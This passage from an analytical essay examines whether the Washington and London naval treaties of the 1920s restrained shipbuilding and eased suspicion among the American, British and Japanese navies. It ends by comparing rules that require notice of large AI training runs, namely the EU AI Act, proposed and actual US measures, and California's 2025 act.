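Naval officers were more suspicious, and some evidence suggests that suspicious people respond least to such signals. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Those who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their beliefs, so costly signals drove opinion further apart. The respondents were not naval officers, but Japanese opinion after 1922 followed a similar pattern. Katō and the Treaty Faction thought the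 limits made Japan safer. According to The National Interest, the navy's later leaders did not accept that Japan had gained strategically.

The arithmetic above treats the receiving government as if it held a single view, but ministers and admirals may disagree. If ministers put the chance that the other side is peaceful at 50 per cent and admirals put it at 20, the same strong signal raises the ministers' estimate to 80 per cent and the admirals' to 50. The government is then reassured only while the ministers are in charge.

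### Present forces and future aims

Restraint can reassure a rival by showing that a state lacks the means to attack now, or that it does not want to attack later. The rival can judge those means by counting ships, but it has to infer what the state wants.

The treaty gave good reassurance about present forces. Arthur Tiedemann, a historian quoted in *Arms Control Wonk*, thinks it made the home territories of both Japan and the United States safe. The ratio protected the United States, and the freeze on fortifications protected Japan. Each government could believe its home territory was safe without trusting the other. The reassurance would last about as long as it took to build a new fleet, and the two years' notice required to end the treaty would give some warning.

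Tiedemann thinks, however, that the treaty left Japan in unchallengeable control of East Asian waters. The safety of China and the Philippines therefore depended on Japan's aims, and other countries could learn little about those aims from the battleships it scrapped.

Even an accurate reading of those aims could become outdated. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, writes that decision makers "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". Clark's thesis argues that Japan was a security-seeker in the 1920s and became a greedy state in 1931. If so, a foreign government that judged Japan's aims correctly in 1922 would have been badly wrong about them ten years later, without having misread any signal. The change was probably more gradual, since Japanese officers were already divided before 1931.

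Mearsheimer (2011) makes a related objection in *Realists as Idealists*, that Glaser's theory is normative rather than explanatory. The theory describes how a rational state should interpret a rival's restraint, but governments may not interpret it that way. The calculation above can show that Hughes's offer gave Japan good reason to trust the United States more in 1921, but finding out whether Japanese trust actually rose requires records of what officials believed.

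## Whether the treaties or tight budgets held navies back

If the naval powers would have built few battleships after 1922 anyway, the treaties deserve little credit for the calm of the 1920s. Testing this requires estimating how many ships of each type the United States, Britain and Japan would have begun or finished between signing the Washington treaty in February 1922 and the London treaty in April 1930 if there had been no limits and no building holiday. The treaties' effect is the difference between that estimate and the actual number.

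### The programmes of 1921

Counting the ships that navies had or were building in 1921 gives a high estimate of how much the treaty held them back. The treaty's list of American ships for scrapping, reproduced by ibiblio, has 28 names in its first group. Fifteen were between 13 and 20 years old, and the navy would probably have retired most of them within a few years anyway. The other thirteen were seven unfinished battleships and six unfinished battlecruisers, including the future carriers Lexington and Saratoga. Britain had four very large new ships under way, according to Erik Goldstein's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer. Japan had not started half of its planned sixteen.

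Navies seldom get everything in their programmes. The Japanese navy had wanted eight battleships and eight large cruisers since 1907, according to the hobby website Old Tokyo, and was still far from having them in 1921. The American General Board wanted the battle fleet of 1,000,000 tons that Braisted describes, but Congress had not agreed to pay for it. On the low estimate, the three navies would have run out of money and finished almost none of these ships.

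### Naval spending before and after 1922

| Year | Britain, navy (£ million) | United States, army and navy ($ million) | Japan, navy (¥ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 48.7 | 293 | – |
| 1919 | 154.1 | 13,548 | – |
| 1920 | 92.5 | 3,997 | – |
| 1921 | 76.0 | 2,581 | About 484 |
| 1922 | 57.5 | 929 | 479 requested, then cut |
| 1923 | 54.1 | 680 | – |
| 1924 | 55.7 | 647 | – |
| 1925 | 60.0 | 591 | About 220 |
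| 1926 | 57.1 | 586 | 280 requested |
| 1927 | 58.1 | 578 | – |
| 1928 | 57.1 | 656 | – |
| 1929 | 56.0 | 696 | – |
| 1930 | 52.3 | 734 | – |

The figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the three columns are not strictly comparable. The British figures, from Hansard's *Royal Navy expenditure*, are net spending for financial years that began in April. The American figures, from Historical Statistics of the United States, are for fiscal years that ended in June and appear to include the army. Fanning puts the navy's share of the total American budget at 12 per cent in fiscal 1922, which would be about $400 million. The Japanese figures after 1921 are budget estimates from a naval history blog, Warshipsresearch's *Japanese preliminary defence budget* (2022), and a news cable in the Otago Daily Times' *The Japanese Navy* (1925).

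Prices had also risen since before the war. According to Hansard (1925), the British navy's budget for that year, excluding pensions and naval aircraft, was £31.9 million at pre-war prices. That was a third less than in 1914.

Britain made most of its cuts before the Washington treaty could have caused them. Its naval spending fell by £100 million between 1919 and 1923, but £78 million of that fall came by the financial year 1921, as the wartime fleet demobilised. Japanese spending kept rising until 1921, then fell by more than half in four years. According to Fanning, the navy took 32 per cent of Japan's budget in fiscal 1922. The British navy minister put its share at about 15 per cent in 1924–25, compared with 7 per cent in Britain (Hansard, 1925). The treaty is therefore more likely to have caused the fall in Japan than the one in Britain, although the 1923 earthquake that destroyed much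 of Tokyo and Yokohama also strained Japan's finances.

### The case for budgets

In August 1919 the British Cabinet adopted the Ten Year Rule, which required the armed forces to plan on the assumption that the empire would fight no major war for ten years. The rule stayed in force until 1932. The GlobalSecurity article *British Naval Policy* explains that it hit the navy particularly hard because the navy needed the largest industrial base. According to Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, the reasoning was that a small peacetime fleet could preserve skills and traditions and expand when danger returned, and that new ships would be more valuable in a war if the government ordered them shortly before it. Hall adds that the Treasury used each approaching conference as another argument against building, since the next treaty might lower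 the limits.

Congress held the American navy back even where no treaty did. Walsh complained in his U.S. Senate history that after 1922 the United States "practically abandoned all naval construction", while other countries built the types of ship that the treaty left free. He wanted a larger navy, but the cruiser figures support his complaint. By November 1928, according to Hansard (1928), the British Empire had completed seven 10,000-ton cruisers and the United States none, though no treaty had stopped the Americans from building them. Fanning reports that as late as 1932 a British observer described the unbuilt part of the American treaty fleet as "phantom vessels sailing on the seas of fancy".

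The Japanese government reduced the navy's budget request in November 1921, before there was a treaty. The army and navy together were to take 44 per cent of the new budget, down from 49 per cent in the previous one. The finance minister said this would not affect the programme of sixteen capital ships. According to Warshipsresearch, the Dutch naval staff did not believe him.

France and Italy provide some of the best evidence for the budget explanation. The treaty allowed both to lay down capital ships in 1927 and 1929, but neither did, and Hall notes that they left their permitted tonnage unused until late in the treaty's life. The limit therefore did not hold them back, although both could also wait with little risk because no other power was building many battleships.

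### The case for the treaties

Tight budgets had not stopped the race by the time the conference met. Britain had its four large ships under way two years after adopting the Ten Year Rule. Despite the strain on its budget, Japan launched the battleship Kaga and laid the keel of a battlecruiser in November 1921, the month Hughes made his offer.

A government short of money may still build warships if it fears a rival's ships more than it fears debt. In that case, a treaty can make saving possible. Takahashi Korekiyo, who became Japan's prime minister during the conference, told Japan's parliament that "because of the Washington Conference" the country could reduce military spending and have a little left over. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) includes his remark and reports that the three largest navies agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships.

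Britain's conduct also suggests that the limits mattered. The treaty allowed it two new battleships, and it laid down both, the Nelson and the Rodney, in December 1922, during deep cuts to naval spending. A government willing to pay for those two might well have paid for some of the four it had given up.

It is harder to say what the United States would have done without a treaty. Harding told a friendly journalist before the conference that if the other powers refused to agree, "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". Maurer and Maurer think a refusal would have helped him get a naval build-up through Congress. Fanning is more doubtful and describes the alternative to a treaty as a gamble on congressional support. Congress did vote for cruisers after the Geneva conference failed, which gives some support to Maurer and Maurer's view.

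The American example also shows why no one can say exactly what the navies would have built without a treaty. Their budgets would not necessarily have been the same, because legislatures vote more money when they are alarmed. The United States would probably have finished its most advanced ships, and Japan would probably have responded with several of its own. Those programmes would have given Britain a reason to build more than the Ten Year Rule implied. All three navies would still probably have fallen well short of their 1921 plans.

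The renewal of the building holiday in 1930 is weaker evidence that the treaties held navies back than the scrapping is. Without the renewal, the powers could have started replacing old battleships in November 1931. But by then the Depression had begun and governments badly wanted to save money, so some would probably have delayed their new ships anyway.

The new cruiser limits changed some definite plans. According to Hansard (1930), Britain dropped three heavy cruisers from its programmes of 1928 and 1929. The United States had planned 23 and accepted a limit of 18. A report of the same statement in Papers Past adds that Japan would stay at twelve and not start the further ones people had expected. Hall thinks Britain and the United States were close to a cruiser race in 1929 that would have taken both well above the limits they accepted.

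### Capital ships and cruisers compared

The Washington treaty limited capital ships but not the number of cruisers, so comparing the two gives a rough test of whether the treaty or tight budgets held navies back. The first cruiser column below comes from Hansard (1925) and the second from Hansard (1930).

| Power | Capital ships laid down, February 1922 to April 1930 | All cruisers laid down, November 1918 to April 1925 | Cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches laid down from the end of 1918 to July 1930 |
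|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| United States | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Japan | 0 | 19 | 13 |
| France | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Italy | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two cruiser columns overlap, so they cannot be added, and both include ships that navies began before the treaty. They also leave out the heavy cruisers of the later 1920s. By November 1928 the British Empire had thirteen 10,000-ton cruisers built or under construction, and the United States had eight. Japan had twelve heavy cruisers by 1930. The GlobalSecurity article *Treaty Cruiser* traces the race to build these ships to Japan's announcement of a large building programme in 1922.

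Britain and Japan had money for large warships. Thirteen cruisers of 10,000 tons displace nearly as much as four battleships of 35,000 tons, and Japan's twelve heavy cruisers displaced about as much as three such battleships. If a ton of cruiser cost about as much as a ton of battleship, both countries could have afforded a few more capital ships. Tight budgets alone therefore do not explain why Japan began none and Britain only the two that the treaty allowed.

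The United States, by contrast, held back on both types between the Washington conference and 1926, as one would expect if Congress was the main restraint. All ten American ships in the 1925 count were Omaha-class light cruisers begun before the conference. The navy laid down no more cruisers until 1926, although the treaty did not limit their number.

The comparison is also weak because navies needed new cruisers more than new battleships. The war had left the largest navies with many modern capital ships, but the US Navy commissioned no cruisers between 1908 and 1923, and Britain's cruiser total fell from 112 in 1914 to 51 in 1928. Even without a treaty, admirals might have put cruisers first.

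The treaty also encouraged cruiser building. Hall observes that the heavy cruiser's design followed almost entirely from the treaty, because designers wanted the most powerful ship that would fall outside the rules for capital ships. Some of the cruisers were therefore a result of the limits on battleships, and without the treaty there might have been fewer. But navies did not move all their savings from battleships to cruisers. Even in 1925, the year of its highest naval spending between 1923 and 1930, Britain spent £16 million less than in 1921.

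### What historians conclude

Hall thinks the limit on capital ships determined the size of the battle fleets, because the powers set it below what they already had. Britain and the United States stayed below their limits on other types of ship until the mid-1930s, partly to save money and partly because they had no obvious enemy. Even so, he credits the 1930 treaty with preventing an increase in cruisers for several years.

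Hall is less convincing on Japan. He argues that after the first scrapping the treaties had very little effect on the strength of its navy, which in 1930 was at or near its limits in every type of smaller warship. But a navy that builds up to a limit is the most likely to build more if the limit disappears. Hall himself reports that Japan timed many ships in its 1931 and 1934 programmes for completion in 1937, immediately after the restrictions ended. This suggests the treaties were delaying ships Japan wanted.

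Fanning ranks the desire for economy and memories of the war above the peace movement as causes of naval limitation. He calls the ten-year holiday a sham because the navies converted some capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. That charge goes too far, since the United States converted only two of its thirteen unfinished ships and the carriers could not fight as battleships.

Maurer and Maurer see American power as the main cause. Austen Chamberlain, then Britain's finance minister, expected the United States to outstrip Britain in a race, and Katō thought Japan was "simply not up to it". On this account, tight budgets helped bring about the treaty, so they are not a rival explanation for the restraint. Maurer and Maurer wrote their article to argue for stronger American nuclear forces, which this reading of 1921 supports, but the two ministers' remarks are good evidence of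 why their governments agreed.

Robert Kaufman's *Arms Control during the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) is one of the more sceptical studies. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, May cites it among works that use the Washington conference to warn against arms agreements without lasting public support. They also warn against relying on public opinion to restrain a rival government that is less answerable to it. The naval record supports the second warning, because after 1930 Congress kept the United States well below its treaty limits while Japan built up to its own.

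Goldstein and Maurer believe that the conference averted a race in very large capital ships. They also blame the treaties for slow British and American rearmament in the 1930s, a criticism that holds only if the treaties restrained at least those two navies.

### Limits and notification

Even if the treaties limited battleship building, the exchange of information may have contributed little. The table shows which ships the treaties limited in total number or tonnage and which ones governments had to report.

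| | Total limit | No total limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty to report new ships** | Capital ships and carriers, 1922–36; American, British and Japanese cruisers, 1930–36 | The main types of warship under the 1936 treaty |
| **No duty to report new ships** | None | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines that navies built for themselves, 1922–30; French and Italian ones, 1930–36 |

In the 1920s the powers had to report ships only of the types whose total tonnage was limited. Any difference between battleships and cruisers could therefore come from the limit, the reporting or both. Because no type was limited but exempt from reporting, comparing types cannot isolate the effect of the limits.

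There is also no good test of reporting without limits on totals. France and Italy accepted no total limit on cruisers in 1930, but they did not ratify that year's treaty, so its duty to report did not bind them either. Hall finds that their rivalry continued into the 1930s, and that their strength in smaller warships, relative to Britain's, rose above the ratio they had accepted for capital ships. The 1936 treaty did require reports without limiting totals, and Hall concludes that the agreements of those years had no effect on what their signatories did. But the treaty came into force only in July 1937, when the powers were already rearming, so it is a hard test of reporting.

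The building holiday gives another reason to think that limits mattered more than reporting. The United States and Japan laid down no capital ships between February 1922 and April 1930, so neither had any new battleship keels to report. Each knew that the other had promised under the treaty to lay down none, and that ordinary observation would make one very hard to hide.

Hall suggests that the Anglo-German agreement of 1935 may have helped Britain even though it did nothing to limit the growth of the German navy. It gave the British a target size for that navy which they did not fear. Without it, he thinks, Britain might have built extra battleships with money it needed for aircraft. If he is right, part of a limit's effect comes from letting a rival know what to expect, and comparing types of ship cannot separate that part from the rest.

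## What the navies believed about one another in the 1920s

Historians have used the private papers of navies and cabinets to find out whether officials became less suspicious of one another after 1922. These papers give some evidence of what governments expected of one another, which shipbuilding records cannot show.

### What would count as less uncertainty

If the treaties reduced uncertainty, the papers should contain some of these changes:

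- **Narrower estimates of rival fleets.** A staff that thinks a rival may have anything from eight to sixteen battleships has to prepare for sixteen. If it knows the number is ten, it can prepare for ten.
- **A better opinion of rival aims.** Officials who once thought war likely would come to think it unlikely, or would find a less hostile explanation for a rival's shipbuilding.
- **Less hedging.** Planners would ask for a smaller margin of safety, or stop preparing for war with a particular country.

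Hedging is the hardest of these to interpret because staffs also prepare for wars they do not expect. William Braisted, in his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, explains that American army planners favoured plans for war with Britain because the danger of invasion justified mobilising a mass army. The existence of a war plan is therefore weak evidence of fear, and changes in the plan and in officers' stated reasons for it are better evidence.

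### Public statements and private papers

Published conference records understate suspicion, because governments that wanted an agreement, or wanted to avoid blame if talks failed, had reason to sound friendly. President Harding publicly welcomed the delegates to Washington in 1921 and assured them of good will. In private, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article, he told Hughes that they would talk sweetly at first, but if the others refused, "we'll say 'God damn you, it's a race!'"

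British ministers were also less frank in public than in private. In his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, Brian McKercher quotes a 1920 Admiralty admission that Britain could hope at most to equal the next strongest navy. The government did not publish it because an enemy might have exploited it. In November 1927, Bridgeman, the navy minister, said publicly that Britain did not object to an American cruiser fleet as large as its own. But the Cabinet did not intend to put this in a treaty, in case Britain later needed more ships.

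Private papers can mislead in the opposite direction, because admirals who wanted more ships had reason to describe their rivals as dangerous. In February 1930 the chief of Japan's Naval General Staff asked a colleague at the London conference for "more and more telegrams about Anglo-American oppression". He expected them to stir up the public and make the Japanese government less willing to compromise. He probably believed the oppression was real, but telegrams written at his request are poor evidence of it.

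### The two Katōs

Katō Kanji, the chief of staff who wrote that letter, was the leading Japanese opponent of the treaties. He was not related to Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had accepted the 60 per cent ratio in 1921. Sadao Asada examined their dispute using Japanese naval records that scholars had not used before. His *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (1993) finds strong and growing opposition to naval limitation beneath the apparent calm of the 1920s, particularly in the Naval General Staff, which planned operations.

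Katō Tomosaburō and Katō Kanji both knew that American industry was far stronger than Japan's, but they drew opposite conclusions. Tomosaburō thought Japan could not win a building race, so he considered avoiding war through diplomacy to be "the essence of national defence". Kanji argued that the Americans needed fewer ships in peacetime because they could build more quickly once a war began. Japan could not build as quickly, so it needed a large fleet from the start. Better information about American shipyards would have supported both arguments.

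At the Washington conference, Katō Tomosaburō assured Tokyo that talk of Anglo-American coercion was a fantasy. Katō Kanji, his chief naval expert, secretly had a telegraph officer send the opposite view to the Naval General Staff. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, Katō Kanji shouted in tears that, for him, war with America had begun.

Katō Tomosaburō, who became prime minister in June 1922, wanted to allow civilians to serve as navy minister and to put the Naval General Staff firmly under the ministry. Katō Kanji, by then the staff's vice-chief, opposed civilian ministers. The cuts that followed the treaty also caused resentment among officers. The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922, for instance, was less than a fifth the size of the previous one.

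Katō Tomosaburō died in August 1923 without making either reform. A Japan Society review reports that Asada regards him as the navy's last effective leader. *Return to great power competition* describes how journalists with good connections in the navy argued each faction's case in public.

### Japan's defence policy of 1923

In February 1923, a year after signing the naval treaty, Japan adopted a new Imperial National Defence Policy, which identified the country's likely enemies. The two general staffs agreed on the policy before consulting Katō Tomosaburō, who was already very ill and reluctantly consented.

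The policy treated the United States as the chief likely enemy of both services. The navy had regarded it as a likely enemy since 1907, but the army had previously put Russia first. According to Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, the policy blamed American economic expansion in China and prejudice against Japanese immigrants, and predicted that "sooner or later a clash with our Empire will become inevitable".

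The Washington treaty had not improved the Japanese general staffs' opinion of American aims. They feared an American attack just when the treaty's limits on ships and bases had made it very hard for either navy to attack across the Pacific. To prepare for one, they adopted a new strategy in which large submarines would wear down the American fleet during its crossing.

Two years later, Admiral Robert Coontz took 56 American ships, including twelve battleships, on a cruise from Hawaii to Australia and New Zealand. Katō Kanji and his subordinates saw the cruise as a rehearsal for an attack on Japan. They had some reason to, because the distance was, as Braisted points out, roughly that from Pearl Harbor to Manila, and Coontz presented the cruise as proof that his fleet could operate far from its bases. The US Navy Department never sent the fleet on a trial run to the Philippines, which Braisted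 attributes to consideration for Japan. But the cruise to Australia and New Zealand was not secret, and what Japanese officers learned from it increased their alarm.

### The Nomura Committee of 1928

The strongest Japanese evidence that suspicion could decline is a confidential report that a navy committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō completed in September 1928. The committee found the Washington treaty advantageous to Japan on the whole. It thought relations with the United States had improved so much since the conference that no remaining dispute was serious enough to cause war. It also expected the Americans to accept peaceful Japanese expansion in China.

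A dissenting opinion attached to the report predicted that rivalry over the Chinese market would lead to war. But the dissenters and the majority agreed that Japan must have 70 per cent of American strength in smaller warships, a ratio the committee called absolutely necessary for the nation's existence. Its members had a better opinion of American aims than the 1923 policy expressed, but they wanted as large a safety margin as ever.

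The committee explained that Japan had accepted 60 per cent in battleships only because the Americans agreed not to fortify their islands, and that Japan had not given up its general requirement of 70 per cent. The committee may also have considered that a navy designed for friendly relations would be hard to enlarge quickly if those relations broke down.

Asada once shared the usual view that Katō Tomosaburō's moderate policy became the navy's orthodoxy in the 1920s. He now argues that Katō himself broke with orthodoxy by abandoning the 70 per cent ratio and the idea of the United States as the likely enemy, both dating from 1907. If this is right, the treaty reassured officers who were already outside the navy's traditional thinking and did little to convert the rest.

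### American estimates of Japan and Britain

American planners considered possible wars with Japan, Britain or both. The table gives some of their judgements, taken from Braisted's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer.

| Date | Document | Japan | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | General Board's draft building programme | A possible partner for Britain in a war with the United States | Would readily seek Japan's help if American merchant shipping threatened its supremacy at sea |
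| October 1920 | Lecture by the war planner Holloway Frost | "Practically certain" to declare war if Britain and the United States were fighting | Unlikely to help Japan in a war that Japan fought |
| March 1924 | Navy War Plans Division's annual estimate | Relations "more acute" than with Britain; expected to join a British war | Might possibly join a Japanese war |
| January 1928 | Estimate by a joint army and navy committee | Would not risk war unless Britain was seriously occupied elsewhere or had promised not to interfere | Would try hard to stay neutral |
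| April 1928 | Navy War Plans Division's annual estimate | Unlikely to attack without a European ally | A possible enemy; after the Geneva quarrel, the division was unsure which ocean was the likelier theatre of war |

The estimates changed little when the Anglo-Japanese alliance ended in August 1923. Seven months later the War Plans Division still expected Japan to join Britain in a war, much as Frost had in 1920. The planners based their forecast on what they thought Japan would gain rather than on its legal commitment under the alliance.

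American officers could also regard the same country as both a possible enemy and a possible friend. In 1923, while preparing for war with Britain, the navy accepted Coontz's suggestion that the United States should cultivate British friendship in the Far East.

By January 1928 the joint committee had a better opinion of Britain and expected it to stay neutral in a Pacific war. It still proposed keeping 500,000 soldiers in reserve to watch the Canadian border, partly because Britain might oppose an American blockade of Japan. Like Nomura's committee later that year, these planners judged a rival less likely to fight but kept preparing in case it did.

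Fear of Britain declined much more after 1930. The American army and navy completed a plan for war with Britain in May 1930, soon after the London conference, but navy planners then almost stopped listing Britain as an enemy in their estimates. An institutionalist would expect this after a successful agreement, but the treaty was not the only cause. Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 gave the planners a more urgent problem, and Hall finds that hostility between Britain and the United States was fading by 1936 because both faced threats from other countries.

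### The Admiralty and the Cabinet on Japan

The Admiralty thought Japan would expand because its population was growing and its industries needed raw materials. According to Maurer (2012), the Admiralty's planners were convinced that this expansion would eventually lead to conflict with Britain. Admiral Beatty feared that Japan could take India from Britain by encouraging a revolt there. Admiral Roger Keyes, his deputy chief of staff, warned that unless Britain could resist, Japan would "gradually but remorselessly push forward her policy of expansion and domination".

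An exchange of building information could hardly disprove a theory based on Japan's population and economy, and what the Admiralty learned about Japanese ships seemed to confirm it. In late 1922 Japan began two cruisers with 8-inch guns, and it later built four larger ones with ten 8-inch guns each. No British cruiser then in service had a gun larger than 7.5 inches, and Beatty considered all the British cruisers out of date.

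British planners took Japan's cruisers as evidence that Japan meant to dominate East Asia. But the Washington Treaty's limit on battleships had encouraged Japan to build cruisers, so the treaty helped worsen Britain's opinion of Japan's aims.

Churchill reached the opposite conclusion as finance minister. He wrote to Prime Minister Baldwin about a war with Japan: "I do not believe there is the slightest chance of it ..." He accepted that Japan would be a dangerous opponent but thought it was too far away to threaten Britain itself, unlike Germany before 1914. He thought an attack on Australia would probably bring the United States to Britain's side, and he expected Japan to attack only if Britain was already in danger elsewhere.

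Maurer thinks Churchill's reasoning was sound even though his conclusion was wrong, because Japan did wait until Germany seemed close to victory in Europe. But neither side was impartial. The Admiralty wanted to spend as much in real terms as it had just before the war. Churchill wanted to cut income tax, which was easier to justify if Japan was no threat. His confidence rested on geography and the balance of power, so it is better evidence for the realist explanation than for the institutionalist one.

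Churchill and some other British leaders thought war with Japan unlikely, and he looked to the Foreign Office for support against the Admiralty. But the end of the alliance with Japan had made the future less certain. Hall notes that many people in Britain and the Empire had thought the British position in the Far East would be secure only while the alliance lasted. Australia and New Zealand had been especially afraid of Japanese expansion.

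### British suspicion of the United States

British officials worried that a large American cruiser fleet could stop the Royal Navy from blockading an enemy, though they did not expect the United States to attack the Empire. McKercher considers American naval expansion more dangerous to Britain than Germany's had been, because the United States was much richer.

The British Cabinet was divided over how to respond. Bridgeman and Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet secretary, insisted on seventy cruisers. Austen Chamberlain, the Foreign Secretary, wanted to maintain good relations with Washington and sought a compromise between Bridgeman and Hankey and their critics. The rancour after the 1927 Geneva conference made that harder. The Cabinet's disagreements were about how many ships Britain needed and how much to concede for American goodwill, and they did not stem from a lack of facts about the American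 fleet.

### The American immigration act of 1924

In 1924 Congress barred most immigrants who were ineligible for American citizenship. Existing law prevented Japanese immigrants from becoming citizens, so the ban in effect ended Japanese immigration.

All three navies treated immigration as a possible cause of war. Japan's 1923 defence policy cited American prejudice against Japanese immigrants more than a year before the US Immigration Act of 1924. The American joint committee of 1928 listed immigration among the disputes that could lead to war. The Admiralty thought that Japan, shut out of the United States and the British Dominions, would have to seize land in East Asia for its growing population.

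Exchanging building information could not settle this dispute, and the naval treaties did not address it. The ratio they set could also seem insulting. Katō Kanji believed that a sovereign country was entitled to equality, so he saw even 70 per cent as a concession. In early 1930 he wrote that the issue was "no longer our naval power per se but our national prestige". Officers who thought this way saw the immigration act and the ratio as evidence of the same American attitude.

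Still, the act did not drive Japan out of the treaty system. Fanning reports that the reaction in Japan was hostile, but interest in naval limitation survived because the government still needed to save money. Oh (2025) argues that the orthodox ideas behind Japanese foreign policy kept Japan committed until 1930, despite the act and the rejection of its proposal for racial equality at the Paris peace conference in 1919. The long delay makes it unlikely that humiliation alone caused the break, though the act probably gave opponents of the treaties a useful argument.

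### Naval staffs, cabinets and diplomats

Cabinets and diplomats were generally less suspicious than naval staffs. Shidehara, Japan's foreign minister for much of the later 1920s, expected peaceful cooperation with the United States, while the Naval General Staff expected war. The two groups differed partly because ministers had to weigh the danger of war against taxes and other needs, while staff officers would take the blame if the navy lost.

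Japanese naval officers disagreed with one another as well as with civilians. At Geneva in July 1927, Japan's chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Kobayashi Seizō, recommended accepting a ratio of about 65 per cent in cruisers and destroyers because he feared a new naval race if the conference failed. The navy's vice-minister in Tokyo, Ōsumi Mineo, rejected the idea and warned that Britain and the United States might leave Japan no choice but "to fight to the death".

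Meeting foreign officers sometimes produced trust. After Katō Tomosaburō died, the American admiral William Pratt wrote to Nomura that he had watched the minister closely at the Washington conference and concluded that the two countries could settle any misunderstanding amicably as long as Katō was in charge. Pratt later helped Hoover reach agreement at London, and Nomura led the optimistic committee of 1928. But Pratt held a minority view in the American navy, and the man he trusted was dead. Meeting foreign officers also didn't always produce trust, since Katō Kanji had attended the Washington conference too and come home angrier.

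By 1930 some of the worst suspicion was inside the Japanese delegation in London. The chief delegate, Wakatsuki Reijirō, sent confidential messages to Tokyo through the ambassador to keep them from his naval colleagues, but the Japanese navy's codebreakers read them.

### Better knowledge of ships and continuing fear of intentions

The powers knew more about one another's capital ships after 1922, because the treaty listed them and limited new ones. This gave war planners firmer information, but they did not give up their plans. A 1923 American plan called for assembling a force at Hawaii 50 percent stronger than the Japanese fleet, which was much easier to plan with a reliable count of capital ships.

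Other estimates were much less certain. The joint committee of 1928 predicted that American factories could be producing 1,500 aircraft a month within thirteen months, while Japan could produce at most 700 a year. The naval treaties provided no figures for testing these predictions. The committee also believed that France had made a secret pact with Japan, so it could not tell from the size of the fleets who would fight on which side.

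Japanese planners correctly guessed the route an American fleet would take across the central Pacific, but they did not know when it would come. Katō Kanji expected a rapid advance, while other officers thought the Americans might wait until they were fully prepared. War Plan Orange left the timing unsettled for much of the decade.

More knowledge could also increase fear. In late 1929 Japan's Naval General Staff studied the 10,000-ton cruiser and concluded that, with its speed, guns and long range, it could link America's scattered Pacific bases. The staff thought such ships had turned the Pacific almost into "an American lake", and therefore insisted that Japan could not compromise on a 70 per cent ratio in heavy cruisers.

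The evidence that the powers feared one another's intentions less is weaker and comes mostly from civilians and a minority of officers. The best support comes from Nomura's committee, which dated the improvement in relations from the Washington conference. But the committee did not attribute the improvement to the exchange of figures, and its members still wanted the same naval ratio as the officers who expected war.

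## Advance notice of large AI training runs

In artificial intelligence, the nearest equivalent to laying a keel is starting a training run, the computation that produces or substantially improves a model. A large run needs thousands of specialised chips, which the developer has to reserve in advance, so the developer usually knows roughly how big the run will be. Governments have used this to require developers to report runs above a certain size, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The size at which a reporting duty begins is called the compute threshold.

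In guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) estimates the number of operations needed to train some language models as about six times the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) multiplied by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

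### What developers have to report

*Article 52* of the European Union's AI Act requires the company that provides a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting a computing threshold or learning that it will. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations over the model's whole development. Above it, the Act presumes that the model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", though the company can argue otherwise.

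The guidelines tell companies to estimate the total number of operations before they start the main run. They are not legally binding, but the European Commission says they will guide enforcement. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the company calculated it. The estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent. The Act sets no waiting period, so a company that settled its plans the day before a run could start on time and notify the Commission nearly two weeks later. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

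The United States planned to require longer notice. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 told the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies developing powerful models. The department surveyed them in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September (Federal Register, 2024). Any American person or company planning a run of more than 10²⁶ operations in the next six months would have reported it by email on a fixed date each quarter. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October. The department would then have sent questions about security, safety tests and who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

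The proposed rule never became an American equivalent of the EU's duty. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as unfinished in November 2024, and President Donald Trump rescinded the order behind it on 20 January 2025.

The Trump administration later set up a voluntary review through Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine certain models before releasing them to other trusted partners. A classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations determines which models are covered. The review therefore applies to finished models and does not give the government advance notice of training runs.

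American states have concentrated on safety plans and accidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers, but developers publish their main report when they release a model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act likewise deals mainly with safety plans and incident reports.

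| Rule | Who tells whom | What sets it off | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Company tells the European Commission | More than 10²⁵ operations in total | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that it will |
| US rule proposed in 2024, never in force | Company or individual tells the Department of Commerce | A run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or a very large computing cluster | Quarterly, for plans up to six months ahead |
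| US Executive Order 14409 | Company gives the federal government access, if it agrees to | Cyber capability | 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| California's 2025 act | Company tells the public, and reports incidents to the state | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | At release, and after an incident |

None of these rules requires one state to notify another. The EU rule comes closest, because an American or Chinese company that sells its model in Europe has to report to a foreign public authority. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk, which any government can read. However, the Commission must protect trade secrets and does not have to publish the size of each training run.

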